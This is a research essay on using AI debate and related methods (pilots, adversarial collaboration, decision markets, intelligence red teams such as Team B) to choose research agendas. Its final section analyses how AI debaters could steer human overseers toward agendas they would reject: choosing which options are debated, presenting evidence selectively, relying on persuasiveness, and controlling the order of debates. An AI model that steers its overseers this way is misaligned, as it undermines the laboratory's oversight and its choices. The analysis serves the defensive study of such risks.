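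This would reveal a bias but not whether debate leads judges to better projects. To test that, researchers need pairs of finished projects in which the one that is harder to explain turned out better in some pairs and worse in others. They would also test whether judges could describe each project correctly after the debate. If debate improved understanding, judges should choose the harder-to-explain project more often when it was better, but not when it was worse. If they chose it more often in both cases, the debaters had only made it more appealing.

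Testing whether debate changes what people propose requires an experiment with real funding. Azoulay (2023) recommended that NIH use its records of all applications, including rejected ones, to check whether peer review penalises risky proposals, and that it run randomised trials of changes to the review process. A laboratory could run a similar trial by telling half its teams that a debate will decide among their proposals and the other half that it will draw lots among those that pass a basic check. It would then compare how soon each group's proposals promised results and how many relied on an existing benchmark. This experiment would take one funding round and would detect a shift towards short-term work before any judge had chosen a winner.

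## Field methods: pilot experiments, adversarial collaboration and conditional forecasts

A laboratory can also use debate to decide what to find out before it chooses. The debaters identify the disagreement the choice depends on and name an observation that would change the choice. The judge then funds that observation and decides once the result is in. This makes the judge's task easier, because the judge has to estimate what the observation is worth but does not have to settle a dispute about the future from arguments alone.

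### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the results of agenda A will be worth either 100 or 0 with equal chance, and those of agenda B will be worth 45 for certain. A laboratory that has to choose now should take A, which is worth 50 on average. If it can wait, it could first run a pilot that correctly predicts A's success or failure 70% of the time.

The pilot has a 50% chance of being favourable. If it is, A has a 70% chance of success and is worth 70, so the laboratory picks A. If it isn't, A is worth only 30, so the laboratory picks B and gets 45. The average is 57.5, compared with 50 for picking A without a pilot, so the pilot is worth up to 7.5. If the pilot takes time from the project, and a shorter project earns proportionally less, the pilot is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about seven weeks of the year.

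A pilot is worth nothing if no result would change the choice. If B were worth only 25, the laboratory would choose A even after an unfavourable result. A debater who proposes a study should therefore have to say which result would make the laboratory switch.

Weak evidence can still be valuable when the choice is close. A perfect pilot would be worth 22.5. The 70% pilot provides a third of that value, even though it removes only about 12% of the uncertainty about A by the usual measure of information.

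Each debater has a reason to propose studies that its own side will probably pass. The judge can counter this by asking both debaters for the probability of each result and looking for studies where their forecasts differ. In the debate over the team-year, the debater for interpretability might give an 80% chance that the tool will find a planted deception that the tests miss, while the debater for testing gives 30%. Within weeks, the developer could reward both debaters according to the accuracy of their forecasts, whereas feedback on the agenda itself would take years.

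### When a small study misleads

A pilot on a small model can miss effects that appear only at scale. One argument for the interpretability tool was that a model may recognise a deception test as a test. A small model might never do so, and the tool would then appear to add nothing in the pilot.

Suppose that in half the cases where A would succeed, its benefit appears only in models too large for the pilot. In those cases, the pilot has a 30% chance of a favourable result, the same as for an agenda that would fail. After an unfavourable result, A has about a 42% chance of success. With B at 45, the laboratory should still switch, but the pilot is now worth only 2.

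If B is worth 35, running the pilot can lower the average result. A laboratory that still believes the pilot is right 70% of the time will switch to B after an unfavourable result, because it thinks A is worth 30 when A is really worth about 42. Its average is then 46, compared with 50 if it had chosen A without a pilot.

If the pilot fails, a good debater for A would point out that the effect may need a larger model, but supporters of any failed pilot can claim this. The judge should therefore ask both debaters before the pilot how large a model the effect requires. Running the pilot at three model sizes would also help, because a benefit that grows with size is some evidence for A, even if it is still small in the largest model tested.

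### Rival theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a test together and agree in advance what each result would mean. AI systems have helped with one such dispute, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

A much larger collaboration compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and the most important network is probably towards the back of the cortex.

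In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. Supporters of each theory helped set the pass and fail criteria, but researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

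| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about the image? | The prefrontal cortex holds it | The back of the cortex holds it, and prefrontal data add nothing | Both areas held its category, but only the back reliably held its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Prefrontal activity surges when the image appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern; 25 of 657 at the back tracked the image's duration |
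| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and visual areas do, briefly | Areas at the back do, for as long as the image lasts | The agreed measure supported neither; an exploratory one found brief links to the prefrontal cortex |

The leading theorists, Stanislas Dehaene for workspace theory and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory, conceded something by co-authoring a paper that lists the failed predictions. But each side added its own interpretation, and neither gave up its theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data. Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, also conceded his bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would find how the brain produces consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* presents the results as support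 for that concession. Koch was conceding that the question was still open, which did not require him to reject his theory.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They had tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, and a theorist could revise those claims while keeping the theory's mathematical core. They also had no agreed formula for combining results from different measurements and called for one.

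A laboratory can avoid some of this trouble because it has to make a decision, not settle a theory. Before the pilot, it could write down which agenda it will choose for each possible pattern of results. The debaters could still reinterpret the data, but the head of research would need a strong reason to depart from the rule.

Time is a harder problem. The teams published their plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, in February 2023 and the results in April 2025, more than two years later and longer than the team-year itself. One round was also not enough, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

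### Experts who disagree about AI risk

Strategic disputes are harder still, because the sides may not find any near-term observation that matters much to both. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), and 11 were experts concerned about AI.

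Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Argument did not account for all of this small movement, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

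Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. An earlier tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, did little to change the views of specialists or superforecasters.

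Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. In an ideal case, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree about the risk.

The real cruxes were much weaker. The table shows each group's median estimates of how likely each event was by 2030 and of the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The two groups' median estimates of that risk without any such condition were about 25% and 0.1%.

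| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
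| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The first question, about dangerous capabilities, was the best one for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

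This is partly because a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. The two groups also disagreed mainly about later events. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and no single event would settle that disagreement about evidence.

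The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asks whether people should trust whichever side turns out to be right about 2030. Early results from the previous tournament favour neither side. In the institute's *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk*, experts and superforecasters did equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both underestimated AI progress.

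These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes debaters will persuade each other to agree, but less so for a laboratory, whose judge may start undecided and only needs an observation that would change one choice. AI debaters could also search through many more possible cruxes than 22 people did in eight weeks. However, if a choice depends on whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%, the best question these participants found would rarely settle it.

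### "If funded" and "because funded"

The forecasts in the last table are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated event happens. A laboratory could ask how likely agenda A is to succeed if the laboratory chooses it, and ask the same about agenda B. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using a decision market to produce such forecasts. Traders bet on the outcome of each option, as they do in replication markets. The decision-maker chooses an option after seeing the prices, and the organisers cancel all bets on the other options.

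A funded project may succeed for reasons other than the funding. Suppose a foundation is considering a project whose team is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong team has an 80% chance of success with the grant and 70% without it, since it can find money elsewhere. A weak team has a 20% chance with the grant and 10% without it. The foundation will visit the team and fund the project only if the team is strong.

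Traders who know this will correctly forecast an 80% chance of success if the foundation funds the project and 10% if it doesn't. The grant appears to add 70 percentage points to the chance of success but adds only 10. The other 60 come from what the visit reveals about the team.

Rosenberg and colleagues ran into the same problem. If a government passes strict AI rules by 2030, the rules may reduce risk, but their passage may also be a sign that AI has become alarming. A forecaster could therefore expect more risk if the rules pass while believing that the rules help. Most participants seem to have forecast this way, so their answers show what they would infer from an event but don't show whether it would be wise to cause it.

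The foundation could solve this by deciding some grants by coin toss and paying traders only on those projects. The result of the toss doesn't depend on the team, so the forecasts would be 50% with the grant and 40% without, which correctly shows a gain of ten percentage points.

### Why honest forecasts require some random choices

Random choice also solves a problem with incentives. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert only raises A to 70%, the manager hires B, cancels the bets on A and pays the expert nothing. The expert does better by also pushing B below 70%, because the manager then hires A, the worse developer,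 and the expert is paid for correcting the forecast for A.

Chen and colleagues proved that honesty can be each expert's best strategy only if the manager gives every option some chance of being chosen. If B has no chance of being hired, two experts who disagree only about B expect the same payment for any given forecast, so no payment rule can make each of them better off by reporting their own belief.

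The remedy is to divide each payment by the probability of the choice that triggered it. If the manager hires A with a 95% chance and B with a 5% chance, forecasts about B rarely count, but when they do, their payments are multiplied by 20. Forecasts about the two developers then matter equally on average, and the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice.

Keeping the forecasts honest means sometimes choosing the worse option. If A is worth 70 and B is worth 45, a 5% chance of choosing B lowers the expected value by 1.25. Reducing that chance to 1% makes the loss smaller but raises the multiplier to 100, so the manager needs a larger budget for the worst case. The proof also assumes that experts make only one forecast and care only about their payment, so it would not cover a debater that was trying to make a particular agenda win.

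A cheaper method is to ask one expert for a recommendation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), a later article by the same four researchers, considers this method for an expert whose incentives match the decision-maker's. A laboratory could try to match incentives by paying the expert a share of the value the project produces, but it would have to measure that value, which may take years.

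Holzmeister and colleagues tested a decision market on a real choice about which research to fund. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 published experiments. The organisers promised to repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random from the other 17. Because each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, bets on the two selected paid 8.5 times as much. The results replicated for 83% of the highest-priced experiments and 33% of the lowest-priced. With 12 in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

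This is good evidence that traders can handle the complicated payments, but their task was easier than choosing an agenda. Selecting a study for replication doesn't change whether its finding is true, so it hardly mattered whether traders were forecasting what would happen if a study was selected or what would happen because it was selected.

Funding lotteries are a natural setting for the next trial, because each proposal in the draw has a known chance of being chosen. A funder that already uses a lottery could run a prediction market on those proposals without adding any randomization. It could then check whether the market prices, or an AI debate about the same proposals, predicted which projects did well.

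### Disputes with no affordable test

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A judge could use these categories to decide what to fund. Debaters can settle a definitional disagreement by agreeing on a definition, and can often look up a disputed fact. Some causal claims need an experiment, and others would be too expensive to test that way. A moral disagreement, such as how much to value people in the distant future, may persist no matter what anyone observes.

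Claims about future models are often untestable because the models don't exist yet. A laboratory can test an alignment method on today's systems, but it can't directly observe whether the method will work on systems that understand the method better than its designers do.

A strategy that affects the whole world also leaves no control group. If a company delays a release to encourage its rivals to slow down, it will see what they do but not what they would have done otherwise, and it can't run a randomized experiment to find out.

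We learn little about the risk of rare catastrophes by waiting. If the concerned group's 20% risk were spread evenly between 2023 and 2100, less than two percentage points would fall before 2030. Seven years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost as likely on the concerned group's view as on the sceptics'. A catastrophe would be very strong evidence, but would come too late to guide the choice.

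In such cases, the debaters can still compare how easily the laboratory could reverse each decision. If it assigns a team to interpretability and moves it to testing six months later, it loses half a year of work, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If the two options otherwise look about equally good, the laboratory should prefer the one it can reverse and set a date to review the choice.

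## Case histories: rival teams and red teams in intelligence and strategy

Governments have often had to act on strategic disputes before anyone could test who was right. Some organised opposition to their own analysts, either by giving a rival team the same evidence or by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. In the best-documented case, historians could check which side had been right when Soviet archives opened decades later.

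### The Team B exercise

In the 1970s, US intelligence agencies wrote a yearly National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces for the president and senior officials. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed these estimates understated the threat. In 1975 the board asked for a competitive analysis, in which rival teams would draw their own conclusions from the same evidence. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put off the request, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

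The rules resembled those of an AI debate. In *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, Cherne called the agencies' analysts the A Team and proposed three B Teams, each with one question and access to everything the A Team knew about it. The teams would work separately, exchange drafts, and then defend their claims in front of equally expert opponents. They could revise their drafts afterwards, but they were not to use the meetings to seek a compromise.

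The rules did not require anyone to decide which team was right. A panel of senior officials was supposed to review the experiment, but *Status of the A Team* (1977), a CIA memo dated 12 January, still listed the panel as a future step eight days before a new president took office.

The three questions were the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet air defence at low altitude, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the team on strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose the members. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team acknowledged that its members were known for taking a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. It had twelve weeks to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. Like an AI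 debater, Team B had an assigned side, but its members already believed in it.

Team B's main criticism was that the agencies assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. US officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons mainly as a way to deter an attack. Team B argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the agencies had missed this because they relied on technical data and neglected what Soviet strategists wrote.

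### What later evidence showed

In CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff compared Team B's claims with later evidence and concluded that virtually all of its criticisms were wrong. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet archives to check the estimates of missile accuracy. The table combines their findings.

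| Question | Team B or the accuracy panel | Official estimate around 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet aims | Within ten years, the Soviet Union might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly | It wanted to be better placed than the US if war came; agencies disagreed about how far it hoped to get | No evidence that its leaders ever thought they could count on winning a nuclear war |
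| Missile accuracy | Better than the official figure | Half of warheads land within about 470 metres | Half landed within 650–700 metres |
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 by early 1984, with a role in attacks on the US | The CIA expected it to be used mainly around the edges of the Soviet Union | 235 by 1984, used as the CIA had expected |
| Finding US submarines | New detection systems might already be in use | Little chance of success within ten years | No such threat appeared |
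| Military spending | The civilian economy would not hold it back in the foreseeable future | Economic pressure might limit it | Growth had just slowed to about 2% a year |

The evidence on aims is the hardest to interpret, and Garthoff thought nobody could fully settle the question. But Podvig found that Soviet leaders argued around 1970 about whether to keep vulnerable missiles, which would be useful only if fired first, or build missiles that could survive an attack. They chose the survivable missiles, which suggests that they cared about being able to retaliate. Garthoff left the air-defence panel out of his assessment, so the table has no row for that panel.

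Missile accuracy mattered because a warhead has to land close to an underground silo to destroy the missile inside. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres. If half of all warheads land within c metres of their targets, and misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, one warhead succeeds with probability

1 − 0.5^((300/c)²)

If two warheads are aimed at each silo and c is 470 metres, the official figure before the exercise, an attack would destroy about 43% of the silos. After 1976 the agencies generally used about 400 metres, which raises the share destroyed to 54%. At 700 metres, close to the true figure, the share is 22%. The official figure already led to an overestimate of the damage, and the revision increased the error.

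This case is a reason not to judge a debate by how well the participants behave. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) praised the two technical panels, including the one on accuracy, for their constructive give-and-take with the agencies. It is less clear that the accuracy panel caused the agencies to revise their estimates. Garthoff attributes the agencies' 1977–1980 overestimates of Soviet missile accuracy to missile tests that went better than expected, rather than to Team B's arguments.

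Team B made a different kind of mistake about submarines. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, but US intelligence had seen no working system. Team B found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a secret system exists, and a 70% chance that US intelligence would miss it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the system exists is

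(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

The failed search is weak evidence that the system did not exist, so it can't support the claim that it did. Team B's better argument was that the agencies were too confident. The agencies had ruled out success within ten years while admitting that they knew little about the research. Their forecast turned out to be right, but that does not show that their confidence was justified.

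The official estimates were often wrong in the same direction as Team B. From 1974 to 1986, every yearly estimate overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. A judge who split the difference between the two teams would often have been further from the truth than one who accepted the official estimate. Garthoff thought the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C". The exercise had no team to argue that the agencies were overestimating the threat.

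### How people used the result

Someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press within weeks. According to Podvig, an influential group of experts and politicians was arguing that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy US missiles in a first strike, and this view was prominent in Team B's report. Fear of a "window of vulnerability" then helped build support for new American missiles and eventually for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. Podvig estimates that Soviet missiles barely reached the feared capability in 1991, a decade after US intelligence had reported it.

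It is hard to know how much of this was due to Team B. Garthoff found that the exercise had little direct effect on the official estimates, though it encouraged like-minded military analysts and made the CIA more cautious about disagreeing with them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also rejected a press claim that Team B had completely reversed the 1976 estimate.

The committee did not try to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. It considered outside review legitimate but thought the choice of reviewers had decided the outcome on Soviet objectives in advance. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue against prominent and articulate opponents. Committee member Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

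Two other senators on the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that a team meant to find out why past estimates had been misleading should consist of people who disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar team in 1962 would have consisted of sceptics about the "missile gap", the earlier fear that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop pointed out that the agencies had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Garthoff confirms this for 1963 to 1968, so the advisory board had a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

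Wallop also objected that the committee could not assess the quality of the two estimates without asking which was more accurate. He was right, though Team B's estimate turned out to be the less accurate one. Pipes later defended the exercise in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) bases its case for Team B partly on the team's criticism of the agencies' methods, including their habit of viewing each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Such criticism can be sound even when the critic's own forecasts are wrong, so a laboratory should score a debater's objections separately from its predictions.

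The agencies also tried presenting the dispute without settling it. A 1977 estimate of Soviet objectives set out two lines of argument. Introducing it in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, Bush explained that there was very little hard evidence on the question. A debate could give a head of research the same kind of summary. This would be more honest than a confident verdict, but the laboratory would still have to choose an agenda.

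### Devil's advocates and red cells

Most organised opposition has left a much poorer record of accuracy than Team B. On 4 October 1973, US intelligence agencies reported that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how Colby responded by trying to create a permanent devil's advocate.

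Many of the officials who would have had to work with the devil's advocate were sceptical. Some thought that playing the role would push a person towards extreme positions, and that colleagues would discount arguments they knew were part of a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that nobody had reason to think was correct. A 1975 compromise would have limited the devil's advocate mostly to controversial judgements and to papers where a mistake could do serious harm, but Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

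Israel did create such a unit in its military intelligence service after the 1973 war. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research there, explained in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that its experienced officers criticise the service's assessments, write papers arguing the opposite, and send them directly to senior decision-makers. This makes it harder for the analysts they criticise to block an objection. But there appears to be no published comparison of the unit's forecasts with those of the analysts it challenged. Hamas's attack in October 2023 surprised Israeli intelligence again. That failure shows the unit can't guarantee a warning, but not whether it has prevented other mistakes.

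The CIA created its Red Cell two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to think unconventionally and provoke thought. It did not intend the group's papers as authoritative assessments. In a March 2003 paper, the Red Cell considered what might follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. Marchio judges the Red Cell a success, but offers no measurement of its effect on accuracy. Counting correct forecasts would be a poor test of the group, because its job is to suggest possibilities. It would be fairer to check how often its papers led analysts to change an estimate, and whether the changes were improvements.

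The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new Director of National Intelligence to put someone in charge of ensuring that agencies carry out alternative, or red-team, analysis where appropriate. It also required regular reviews of finished intelligence reports. Reviewers check, for example, whether a report describes its sources properly, expresses uncertainty and considers alternatives. They can finish these checks within weeks, but a report that passes them all can still be wrong.

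In spring 2011, US officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, a question that was answered within months. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports estimates from 30% or 40% up to 95%. A red team that reviewed the evidence gave some of the lower estimates. President Obama found the discussion confusing and treated the chance as roughly 50–50.

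Disagreement among advisers does not by itself justify an estimate of 50–50. If four equally reliable advisers gave probabilities of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, their average would be about 69%. A head of research who puts every disputed question at 50–50 discards the information in the advisers' estimates.

Bin Laden was there, but one event is weak evidence of which advisers were better judges. An adviser who said 95% gave bin Laden's presence about 2.4 times the probability that an adviser who said 40% did. An adviser who said 95% out of overconfidence would have received the same credit. The red team may have improved the decision by making officials prepare for the possibility that he wasn't there, even though its estimates were further from the outcome.

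Intelligence agencies could learn more by comparing their old forecasts with what happened. Garthoff draws on a 1989 CIA review that did this for forecasts of Soviet forces. Of 17 new systems, 10 entered service later than forecast and only one entered earlier. An agency could check its red teams the same way by recording their probabilities beside the official ones.

### Controlled studies

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without an opponent. Management researchers have mostly tested two methods. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan without having to offer another, which is closer to a research proposal with a critic. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan from opposing assumptions, which is closer to a debate between two research agendas.

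*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of many laboratory experiments. People made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation, a baseline much like consultancy. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Criticism alone may therefore provide much of the benefit, which would suit a laboratory that has one serious proposal and no obvious rival.

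*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in groups of business students analysing a case. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations and assumptions than groups that sought consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decisions. A laboratory that judged debates by whether its researchers liked them could therefore drop a method that worked.

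In that study, "better" meant rated higher by expert judges. The students worked on a business case, so nobody carried out their recommendations to see which would succeed. A group that has to list and attack its assumptions will probably write a more thorough analysis, and judges may reward thoroughness even if the choice is no better. Many studies of strategic decisions rely on ratings like these. Some of the experiments Schwenk reviewed used prediction tasks with known answers, but such tasks are much simpler than choosing a strategy.

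*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who sincerely disagreed with their group to people who had been told to disagree. Sincere dissenters were better at stimulating other members to think of good solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the assigned position. The study measured the ideas people produced, not whether they reached a correct decision, but it supports the officials who told Colby that an assigned role would feel artificial.

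Intelligence analysts also use methods that need no opponent. In analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA officer Richards Heuer, an analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* by asking 50 analysts for the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from the information they gave the analysts.

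Analysts who were trained in the method and used it were slightly less accurate than the others. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% with a simple calculation, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts. The task was artificial, and the method might help more when analysts have to think of the explanations themselves. But a laboratory that tests debate should also test whether averaging several independent forecasts works as well as debate.

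### Would AI debaters meet the conditions for multiple advocacy?

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that advisers who sincerely disagree should argue in front of the president. He set three conditions for this to work. No side should have much more power, information, expertise or skill at persuasion than the others. The president or a senior aide must take part and keep the process fair. There must be enough time for a real exchange.

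Team B fell short on the first two. Both sides had the same evidence, but the agencies' junior specialists faced famous opponents, and the Senate committee found that officials had loosely supervised the team studying Soviet objectives. Team B also had only twelve weeks, which it thought was too little, and it admitted that its report had flaws as a result.

AI debaters could meet the first condition more easily than people can. Two copies of one model have the same skills, and a laboratory can give them the same documents and computing time. Neither can intimidate the other with a reputation. But one case may still be easier to argue than the other. Copies are also less likely than George's advisers to notice different things, because the advisers would come from different departments with their own sources and experience. A laboratory could get some of this variety by letting each debater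 consult a different group of researchers.

AI debaters also save time, because they can read thousands of papers and write a reply in minutes, but the head of research still needs hours or days to check the claims that matter. If the debaters produce arguments faster than the judge can check them, the exchange will not meet George's third condition, however long the transcript is.

A debater with an assigned side is closer to a devil's advocate than to one of George's advisers. It has a stronger incentive to argue well than most devil's advocates, because it loses reward if it argues weakly. That may make its criticism more thorough, but the judge still knows that the debater would have argued the opposite if told to. A laboratory could therefore also ask several models privately for their own recommendations, and have the ones that disagree explain why.

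The second condition depends on people. George wanted the aide who managed the process to be neutral, to strengthen the weaker sides and to bring in advocates for options that had none. In a laboratory, this person would choose the debaters, check that both had the same evidence and decide when an outside expert should join. The job should not go to someone whose team stands to gain from the verdict, or to the AI system whose proposals are being debated.

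## Could debaters steer their overseers toward particular agendas?

An AI system that proposes research directions, argues for them and then carries them out can influence a laboratory's agenda at every stage. Some of that influence is welcome. If a debater points out that two other teams have already tried an experiment and failed, the laboratory should change its plans. Steering, by contrast, is a systematic shift in what a laboratory or field researches that its human overseers would reject if they understood it.

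Steering pushes research in one direction, so random mistakes don't count, but it doesn't have to be intentional. Bowkis and colleagues argued similarly that errors in automated research can cause harm even if nothing is trying to cause it. A model that happens to write better proposals for benchmark projects could lead a laboratory to work mostly on benchmarks without aiming to.

The definition is hard to apply, because the overseers would have to know what they would think if they understood more. In practice, they can look for verdicts that change with details everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the order of the debates or which company built the debaters.

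### Four routes

An AI system could steer its overseers most directly by choosing which options are debated. If it leaves out the best agenda, the laboratory will miss it even if the debaters argue honestly and the judge decides well. The US Senate's intelligence committee thought that the choice of Team B's members had settled the team's conclusions in advance, and the choice of options could likewise settle the outcome of a debate.

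Evidence can also be selective without being false. Automated research may produce more papers than anyone can read, so a laboratory might ask an AI agent to pick the important ones. Bowkis and colleagues pointed out that the laboratory would then depend on the agent's judgement. An opposing debater would mention an omitted paper only if it knew about the paper and mentioning it would help its own side.

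Persuasiveness can shift a verdict even when it is unrelated to who is right. One debater may write more clearly, or one agenda may be easier to make sound attractive.

Finally, two copies of one model may prefer the same agenda. Assigning sides makes one copy argue for the agenda it likes less, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argue better for positions they hold. Suppose this lets agenda A win 55% of debates that it should win half the time. A laboratory that assigned 40 teams in proportion to wins would then put 22 on A instead of 20, a difference that would be hard to notice. But the extra teams would publish results for the next year's debaters to cite in A's favor, so the imbalance could grow.

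### Setting the order of debates

Suppose a panel of three people has to choose between interpretability (A), deception tests (B) and better containment of AI systems (C). The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The laboratory holds one debate between two agendas, and the winner then faces the remaining one. If the debates don't change anyone's ranking, the results are:

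| First debate | Winner | Second debate | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The agenda left out of the first debate always wins, so whoever sets the order of the debates decides the outcome. Nobody has to lie, and every verdict correctly reflects what most of the panel prefers. Political scientists call this power agenda control, where "agenda" means the order of business.

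Such cycles are probably uncommon on a small panel. If three people each ranked three agendas and every ranking were equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. But the order of debates also matters when the agendas are close, even with a single judge. If each debate is a coin toss, the agenda that sits out the first debate has a 50% chance of winning overall, and the other two have 25% each.

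The laboratory could instead hold a debate between every pair. In the example, each agenda would win once, and the panel would see that the debates had not settled the matter. This takes three debates instead of two, but with ten options it takes 45 instead of nine. Drawing the order by lot requires no extra debates and prevents anyone from steering the result by setting the order, though it leaves the result partly to chance.

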